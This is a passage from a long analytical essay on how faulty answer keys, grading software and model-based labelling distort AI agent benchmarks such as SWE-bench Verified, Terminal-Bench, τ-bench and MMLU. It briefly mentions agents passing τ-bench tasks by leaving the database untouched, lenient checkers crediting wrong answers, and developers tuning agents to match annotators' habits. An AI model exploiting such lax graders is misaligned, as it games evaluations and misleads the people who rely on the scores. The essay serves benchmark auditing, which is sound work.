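With half the keys wrong, a close ranking can easily reverse. An agent whose pass rate on wrong-key questions is 2 points higher than its rival's can erase the rival's true 2-point lead. Developers who tune an agent on BIRD also have a strong incentive to make it copy the annotators' habits, and may do so without noticing.

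SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 held up better. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 read each task along with recorded runs and test results, and flag problems as major (the task is unsolvable) or minor (someone with enough expertise can work around the problem). They then recalculated the public leaderboards without the flagged tasks.

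On SWE-bench Verified, removing the tasks with major problems raised scores by about 5 points and left the top four systems in the same order. Most of the others among the new top 15 moved by one or two places. Removing the tasks with minor problems as well kept the top three in order but shook up everything below them:

| System on SWE-bench Verified | Public rank | Without major problems | Without major or minor problems |
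|---|---|---|---|
| Warp | 11 | 15 | 4 |
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 5 | 7 | 13 |
| Sonar Foundation Agent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 15 | 14 | 7 |

Warp falls four places under one definition of a bad task and rises seven under the other. After the broader cleaning, the systems from 4th to 15th place all score between 87.5% and 88.3%. Judging from the scores, roughly 390 tasks were left, so about three tasks separate 4th place from 15th. The audit mainly shows that these systems never had a meaningful order.

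The ranking on Terminal-Bench 2 changed more. Codex with GPT-5.5 stayed first, but when the researchers removed both kinds of flagged task, Terminus-KIRA with Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 11th to 4th and ForgeCode with Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 5th to 12th. The three ForgeCode entries gained 6 to 7.5 points from the removal, while most of their rivals gained 11 to 14, so ForgeCode must have passed more of the flagged tasks than most of its rivals. It may have been good at guessing what unfair tests required, or some of those tasks may have been merely hard, in which case ForgeCode deserved credit for passing them.

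The main weakness of deleting tasks, compared with correcting them, is that it can't distinguish these explanations. It also raises scores whenever the deleted tasks are harder than average, whether or not they are broken. When people checked 25 of the major problems flagged in SWE-bench Verified, they fully confirmed 92%. In a separate check of findings from 12 benchmarks, made without recorded runs, they fully confirmed 73% of the major problems and 63% of the minor ones. A ranking that excludes only tasks with major problems is therefore more believable than one that also excludes tasks with minor problems. Wang and colleagues could strengthen the case by also deleting unflagged tasks of the same difficulty and comparing how much the ranking changes.

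### Sound labels and faulty scoring software

A leaderboard can be wrong even if every answer key is right, because the scoring software can misapply the keys. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, rechecked two well-maintained leaderboards from their published records, without running any agent.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) tests the same models with different scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools. On 41 of τ-bench's airline tasks, HAL's general-purpose scaffold scored 13 points below one designed for the benchmark. This gap doesn't by itself show that the general scaffold is worse at the tasks, because τ-bench grades a conversation only if it formally ends, for instance when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The general scaffold often sent a closing message and quit without formally ending the conversation. The grading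 software graded 51% of its conversations, compared with 98% for the specialised scaffold, and recorded the rest as failures.

When Liu graded the missing conversations under the benchmark's own rule, the general scaffold's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, which closed its gap with the specialised scaffold. Of the 351 possible pairs among the two scaffolds' 27 runs, 48 switched order. Much of the gain came from tasks that an agent can pass by leaving the database alone, a known weakness of this benchmark, but the specialised scaffold had already been graded with the same leniency. On tasks that require a change to the database, accuracy rose from 28% to 33%, and in all 23 newly passed conversations the agent had made the required change itself.

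In the formula, the two scaffolds had different values of k. A labelling error usually affects every agent that attempts the task, so much of it cancels when agents are compared. But this error, which double labelling would not have found, depended on how an agent ended the conversation, so it fell almost entirely on one scaffold.

The other leaderboard belongs to τ²-bench, whose developers sometimes correct the grading code and regrade old runs. One correction, which they announced and documented, reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise orderings among 17 submissions on banking tasks and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth to a tie for fifth. The correction is an improvement, but scores from before and after it are not comparable. There was also a bug in the regrading command. For four files of telecoms runs, it failed to recognise the type of agent and rebuilt the environment without the customer's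 tools. Scores dropped by 59 to 82 points, and the program printed a result without a warning.

HAL's maintainers confirmed the problem within five weeks and now describe the general scaffold's scores as a lower bound. The archived numbers haven't changed, so anyone who copied them earlier still has the old ranking.

### What a benchmark can publish

Readers can judge a ranking for themselves if the benchmark's developers publish a few alternative versions of it. The simplest way to produce these is to score the models against each labeller's answers separately, as *DelegationBench* does. This takes no extra work if the developers kept the original labels, unless the keys are database states or tests. In that case, they have to turn each labeller's reading into a key that a program can run, but only for the disputed tasks.

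NIST's *Judgment Sets ("Qrels")* outlined a plan to rank question-answering systems under 100,003 different answer keys. Most of the keys came from choosing one judge at random for each question. Four others combined the judges' labels by adjudication, by strict majority, by accepting any answer that at least one judge accepted, and by accepting only answers that all the judges accepted. If the adjudicated key produces a ranking similar to those from the other three combined keys, the adjudicator's decisions have little effect on the ranking.

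Ranking the models on the unanimous items alone is also useful, because it shows whether the order changes, but it shouldn't replace the main ranking. Those items are easier on average, so strong models will score close together near the top, and labellers can be unanimously wrong. Suppose A passes 450 of 500 tasks and B passes 440. On 12 of the tasks the two labellers disagreed, and one model did what the first labeller's reading requires while the other did what the second's requires. The adjudicator's rulings favour A on nine of these tasks and B on three. Without the disputed tasks, A's lead is four tasks instead of ten. If the adjudicator had ruled the other way every time, B would lead by two. Reporting all three margins shows readers that the order of A and B depends on how the adjudicator ruled on those 12 tasks.

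Confidence intervals should cover the labels as well as the tasks. Most published intervals come from redrawing the tasks at random, which treats every key as certain. It takes only one more step to include doubt about the labels:

1. Draw as many tasks as the benchmark has, at random and with repeats allowed.
2. For each drawn task on which the labellers differed, pick one labeller's answer at random.
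3. Score and rank the models, and repeat the whole process several thousand times.

A model's interval is the spread of its rank over all the repeats. The same simulation gives the probability that any two models swap places, which Parry and colleagues calculated from 10,000 random combinations of their assessors' labels. The result will still be too optimistic, because it leaves out errors on which everyone agreed. If a blind check of agreed items found that 3% were wrong, the simulation can also change the labels of 3% of agreed items at random, although real errors may favour one model more than random changes would.

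*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard include an audit trail: how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests enforce, what the developers did about leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset. It also criticizes OpenAI for announcing how many tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro were broken but not which ones. Without the labels for each task, nobody else can recalculate the rankings.

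For the scoring software, Liu suggests reporting each score with the grader's version and the share of runs it graded. If the airline results had been reported as "Accuracy 30%, graded 51%", readers would have known that only about half the runs were graded. After a correction, the developers should publish the old and new rankings side by side.

If two models change places between these versions, the honest way to list them is as a tie.

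## Can models or programs replace the human labellers?

Models and programs can do much of the labelling, but several models often make the same mistake, and a program repeats its mistakes exactly. Agreement between them can therefore be weak evidence that a label is right.

The reason to try replacing human labellers is the time they take. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark that asks models for professional work such as spreadsheets, slide decks and diagrams. Experts in the occupation compare unlabelled pieces of work, and each comparison takes over an hour. The published results use nine comparisons per model on each of 220 tasks. At an hour each, that is about 2,000 hours for one model, or roughly a person's working year, though ranking several models' work in one sitting would reduce this.

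### Models as labellers and adjudicators

A model can replace one of the two labellers. Khan and Farea (2026) did this in *Grounding LLM Agents in Business Processes*, for a test of whether agents can find the right services in a company's software. A program generated 251 candidate queries with suggested labels, and one author and Claude each reviewed all of them. For 250 of the 251 queries, they agreed on whether to keep the query, with a kappa of 0.665.

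Only one set of counts fits those figures. The reviewers agreed on keeping 249 candidates and rejecting one, and they split on the last. If they had also agreed on that one, kappa would be 1, and if either had kept the candidate that both rejected, it would be 0. So the kappa is almost uninformative. Their perfect agreement on all 415 labels for the kept candidates isn't much more informative, because both had seen the suggested labels. Khan and Farea acknowledge that this measures agreement on corrections and not independent labelling. The human could have checked whether the suggestions were right by labelling a few dozen queries before seeing any suggestions.

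*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents learn from earlier failures, so its answer key has to record what went wrong in each of 1,821 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash independently marked the steps where each failure occurred, named its type, explained its cause and rated it core or marginal, depending on how much it had hurt the result. A human expert settled conflicts over any failure that at least one model had rated core.

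The two models' agreement on the type of failure ranged from a kappa of 0.230 to 0.641, so the expert had many disagreements to settle. The weakness of this method is that no person reviewed a failure if both models missed it, or if both called it marginal when it was serious.

*From Images to Tasks* (Ye, Counts and colleagues, 2026), a study of what people ask AI assistants to do with pictures, used a model as the adjudicator. Of the 864 items, 500 (58%) needed adjudication, so the model decided most of the final labels, and its accuracy mattered more than that of the first two labellers. On 71 sampled items, the model's rulings matched a human's with a kappa of 0.579. That is modest for a step meant to correct the first two labellers, although a second human might not have done better on items this contentious.

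Models agree closely with human annotators on some tasks. In *RegioZH* (2026), which tests whether language models understand regional Chinese expressions, a majority vote of three commercial models agreed with human annotators on 87 of 100 explanations of terms (kappa 0.788) and on 84 of 100 classifications of errors (kappa 0.740).

### Why models make the same mistakes

Models learn from much of the same text, so they pick up the same misconceptions. An unclear question can also lead them all to the same reading. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) measured how often models make the same mistake on multiple-choice questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with the 26% or 27% expected if their answers had been unrelated.

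The third annotator reviews only items on which the two labellers disagree, so an item escapes review when both models give the same wrong answer. Of every 100 items that both models get wrong, about 26 would escape review if their answers were unrelated, compared with 64 to 74 at the measured rates of agreement.

Adding more model votes doesn't solve the problem. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight model answers to each question in several medical tests. On three of the tests, between 13% and 22% of the unanimous answers were wrong. On the hardest test, 79% of them were. Some of the models were small, with only 8 billion parameters, and stronger ones should do better on the same questions. But people write new benchmarks to be hard for the strongest models, so the result for the hardest test may be more relevant.

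The study also told the models to play devil's advocate, which changed none of 746 unanimous verdicts. Showing them retrieved documents with evidence against the answer overturned 14% to 26.5% of the wrong verdicts and only 3% to 5.5% of the correct ones. Asking a model adjudicator to be sceptical therefore probably won't achieve much, and it is more useful if it can look something up, query the database or run the code.

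### Human agreement as a yardstick

Most model graders have no perfect key to be compared with, so researchers check whether the grader agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts agreed with each other on only 71% of comparisons, so a grader could not be expected to match a given expert on 95%. Their automatic grader agreed with the experts on 66%.

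A gap of five points sounds small, but it can hide a larger difference in accuracy. Suppose every comparison has one right answer out of two, and that all errors are independent. Two experts who are each right with probability q agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

which is 71% when q is about 82%. To agree with such experts 66% of the time, the grader has to be right about 75% of the time. So the experts would be wrong on 18% of comparisons and the grader on 25%. A grader that was always right would agree with the experts 82% of the time, which is more often than they agree with each other. Human agreement is therefore not a ceiling, and a grader that reaches it may still have room to improve.

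(The assumption of one right answer is doubtful here, since experts also judged style and layout. Some of the 29% disagreement must be taste.)

The comparison also doesn't show whether the errors consistently favour one model. With nine human comparisons per task, one expert's odd preference largely averages out, but any bias an automatic grader has toward one model's style will recur across all 220 tasks. Hiding the models' names may not prevent this, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human comparison and don't consider their grader a full substitute.

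### Models as auditors of existing keys

Auditing an answer key requires less of a model than labelling does, because the key already exists and the model only has to flag items for a person to recheck. Reviewing every item by hand is often infeasible. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) describes manual review as prohibitively expensive at the scale of MMLU, which has 14,000 multiple-choice exam questions in 57 fields.

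BenchGuard, the tool in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, audits agent benchmarks by comparing the parts of each task. A model receives the instructions, the reference program, the scoring script and a description of the environment. It works out what the task requires, then traces the reference program line by line to see whether it does that. Next it checks whether the script scores what the instructions specify, whether the instructions omit anything essential, and whether the environment can run the task. Each finding cites the conflicting lines, and findings that a single fix would resolve are merged at the end.

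Many of the faults are obvious when a task's instructions are compared with its reference program and scoring script. Two tasks in ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific data analysis, had passed several rounds of human review with such faults. One tells the agent to use a file called `ecg_1000hz.csv`, but the reference program reads `bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv`. The other asks for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the scoring script searches for the name "Foscarnet".

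The benchmark's authors confirmed 12 such defects among its 102 tasks. Without access to any agent's solutions, the best model identified 10 of the 12 and the other four identified 7 each. These aren't true detection rates, because the list of 12 came from the audit and so omits any defect that every model missed.

BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, provides a fairer test. Experts had independently revised 17 of the 50 tasks in one subset, fixing 24 problems. The best single model found 13 of these problems, and five models together found 20. Requiring at least three models to agree, as a way to reduce false alarms, would have lowered the number found to 11.

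BenchGuard's false-alarm rate is unknown. The five models produced 383 findings on the 50 tasks, many of them duplicates, and 272 matched nothing that the experts had changed. An unmatched finding can still be correct. In one task, all five models noticed that the reference program drops two samples that the instructions never mention, which the experts had missed. The researchers reviewed the 272 and considered 24 to be strong possible faults, which came down to five distinct problems. If none of the other 248 was a real fault, about 65% of all the findings were false alarms. The models were also a generation or more behind today's best.

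### When every model contradicts the key

A method that takes even less work uses answers that models have already given. If many models choose the same option and it isn't the key, the key may be wrong. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports a test of this idea by Liang Yue and Eric Vance at the University of Colorado Boulder. MMLU isn't an agent benchmark, and a key that is one letter out of four is much easier to audit than a database state or a set of tests.

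Yue and Vance ran 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 MMLU questions. On 69 of them, all 12 models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. MMLU-Redux, an expert review published with *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), had already found the key wrong for 34 of the 69. Yue and Vance examined the other 35, judged 29 keys wrong and left six unresolved. That makes 63 wrong keys, and the models' shared answer was right for 61 of them. One of the remaining two questions had no fully correct option, and for the other the experts chose a different answer from the models.

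In one question, a person in the United States buys an entertainment system made in China. According to the key, both US net exports and GDP fall. All the models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is right, because the import adds to consumption exactly what it subtracts from net exports.

The 34 earlier corrections are the stronger evidence because those experts made them without reference to the 12 models' answers. Yue and Vance picked the other 35 keys because every model contradicted the key, so they didn't judge them blind. Going by the experts' verdicts alone, almost half of the 69 keys were wrong. The share is 91% if Yue and Vance's verdicts are also right.

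MMLU-Redux had corrected the keys for 85 of the 5,406 questions, but the models were unanimous against only those 34. The method would have missed the other 51 wrong keys.

Using unanimous disagreement among models to flag wrong keys also works less well on harder questions. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) describes three disputed GPQA Diamond questions that the researchers checked by hand. In one, independent evidence suggested that the key was wrong, another was ambiguous, and in the third the models had fallen for a wrong option. Three questions are too few to prove much, but a simple calculation shows why the results might differ on harder material. Suppose 2% of keys are wrong and the models unanimously contradict 40% of those, as they did in MMLU. If the models also share a wrong answer on 0.1% of the sound questions, 89% of the flagged keys are wrong. That falls to 21%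 if difficult material leads them to share a wrong answer on 3% of the sound questions.

*From Small to Large* (2026) combines both approaches on medical questions that 12 models had answered. Claude Opus 5.5 audited 612 of the questions without seeing the models' answers. It chose its own answer first and then judged the key. A second reviewer, told to defend the key, re-examined each of the 136 objections and dismissed 11.

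| Questions | Audited | Objections that stood | Key wrong or outdated | Ambiguous, or another answer equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| All 12 models missed it | 107 | 65 | 19 | 46 |
| All 12 models solved it | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row covers the questions on which every model already agrees with the key. An auditor with the same knowledge and misconceptions would agree with it too, so the row doesn't prove that the auditor raises no false alarms. False alarms are most likely among the 107 questions that every model missed, and no clinician ruled on those. Only 25 of the 125 objections are that the key is wrong or outdated. The rest concern ambiguity, which is harder for anyone to settle.

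A simple program can raise false alarms as well. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) looked for exam questions that had appeared in more than one year with different official answers, and its detector flagged 27. Human readers found that only two were real conflicts. In 14 cases the question referred to a figure that had changed between years and was missing from the extracted text, and nine differed only in spacing or punctuation.

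### Keys computed by a program

A program can also produce the answer key, as one did for RECON's case files. It calculates the answer by applying the rules to a set of facts, such as a person's income and dependants. A template or a language model then turns the facts into text. A designer can generate thousands of cases this way, or change one fact and recalculate the answer.

If a program calculates the answer key, a mistake in one of its rules affects every case that uses the rule. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine benchmarks that require a system to apply written rules to a case. One of them, RuleArena Tax, includes a form that requires subtracting one line from another and entering zero if the result is zero or less. The program that calculates the keys left out the second step. In one case it carried forward −$1,090 instead of zero, so the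 key listed a refund of $387 when the taxpayer actually owes $703.

Adding the missing step changed 27 of the 300 keys and cut Claude Haiku 5.5's lead over Gemma 4 31B from 14 cases to 4. Another part of the benchmark, which analyses the individual rules, already applied the zero correctly, so comparing the two parts would have exposed the error.

Rerunning the program that produced an answer key would not reveal the program's errors. OpenExempt, a benchmark on bankruptcy law, has questions on how much of each asset a person can protect from creditors under each legal exemption. Its program applied every exemption only once, even where the benchmark's notes allow it twice. For an $8,200 car, the program gave $4,450 as the most a person could protect, while the benchmark's final answer protected the full $8,200 under the same exemption. When Xiao and Cai reran the code, they got the same values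 as published, including the inconsistencies.

These values also appear in later tasks as steps the model may treat as solved. Xiao and Cai tested the effect on 69 cases, after adding assumptions that made the right answer clear. Haiku got 50 right with the original steps, 68 with corrected steps and all 69 with no steps. The original steps had a much smaller effect on the other two models, which each got between three and four fewer cases right than with no steps.

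Even a program that gives the right answer may calculate it incorrectly. In a tax case from DeonticBench, Alice supports her father Bob, and the law allows $2,000 for each of them. The reference program counts Bob twice and leaves Alice out, which also comes to $4,000, so a check of the final amount misses the error. The error would show up in a case with different facts, or if somebody used the program to train or explain another system.

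In agent benchmarks, a program often checks the final state. A scheduling task in WorkArena++ requires a gap of at most one hour between requests, but its checker allows 24 hours and accepted a two-hour gap in Xiao and Cai's test. In a task from TheAgentCompany, the agent has to tell each manager what some equipment costs and whether the budget covers it. The checker looks only for the totals, so it gave full credit to replies that told the managers the opposite of the right budget decision.

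Xiao and Cai chose which examples to inspect, so these faults don't give an error rate for program-made keys. They also used models to help with the reading, and no domain experts took part.

Generators and checkers are most likely to share an error when both draw on the same source. In Khan and Farea's benchmark, one system gives the agent the valid codes and a mock server rejects invalid ones. Both use the same lists, which the researchers typed in by hand. With the valid codes supplied, agents made an invalid call in only 3 of the 101 runs in which they tried to write data. If one of the lists contained a wrong code, the agent would use it and the server would accept it. Khan and Farea acknowledge that the result is partly true by construction.

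The study also used a separate checker program, which reread the original service descriptions and process files and confirmed that the database matched them. But it couldn't check 45 links between business activities and the data they use, because a person had written them and there was nothing to compare them with. The labels of 79 of the 138 test queries depend on these links, and the study's entire reported improvement comes from those 79.

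Programs work best for checks that need no interpretation. Each label in PolicyGuardBench marks whether an agent's run broke a policy. Xiao and Cai grouped the benchmark's records by their complete text and found 279 groups in which identical inputs had opposite labels. In the stricter of the benchmark's two test sets, any system that always gives the same answer to the same input must disagree with at least 61 labels. The check doesn't identify which labels are wrong, but it covers every record and costs almost nothing to run.

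### What people still have to decide

Five models audited all 50 BIXBench tasks, not just a sample, in under 12 minutes for $14.38. Models and programs can check more tasks than a panel of experts, faster and for much less money, so it makes sense to give them the first pass over everything and save people's time for three kinds of work.

A program needs exact rules, so somebody has to settle every vague clause before it can run. RuleArena's airline tasks don't say how to allocate baggage when several allocations follow the rules. A later study added the aim of minimising the cost, which makes the key unique but, as Xiao and Cai point out, also changes the task. If two models read a vague clause in the same way, the problem is even harder to notice, because the record shows no disagreement. The airline should decide what it owes a delayed customer, and the benchmark's designers should write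 that decision into the policy.

A generated case can be consistent but unrealistic, because nobody would bring it to an agent. GDPval instead takes its tasks from the actual work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, and each task went through about five human reviews. Using answer keys that are easy to produce may also skew benchmarks towards questions with fixed answers. Ye and colleagues compared 253 benchmarks with over 40,000 conversations in which people had uploaded images. The benchmarks concentrated on perception and on reasoning towards fixed answers, and did comparatively little to test common jobs such as producing text, code or data.

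**Final judgment on flagged items.** A person can check a suggested label faster than they can write one. In Khan and Farea, one author took 205 minutes to rewrite the links for ten business activities from scratch. A language model proposed 53 links for the whole set, of which 42 were right, and it missed three. Someone who knows the business can quickly strike out the 11 wrong links, but noticing the three missing ones takes longer because nothing on the list points to them.

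Reviewers can also work too quickly to check findings properly. The BenchGuard researchers went through their 272 unmatched findings in under an hour, or about 13 seconds each. That is long enough to dismiss a trivial warning but not to redo a statistical analysis. When a finding would change a key, a reviewer should work out the answer before reading the model's argument. OpenAI's engineers did this with the flagged SWE-Bench Pro tasks and found more faults than the agents' review had.
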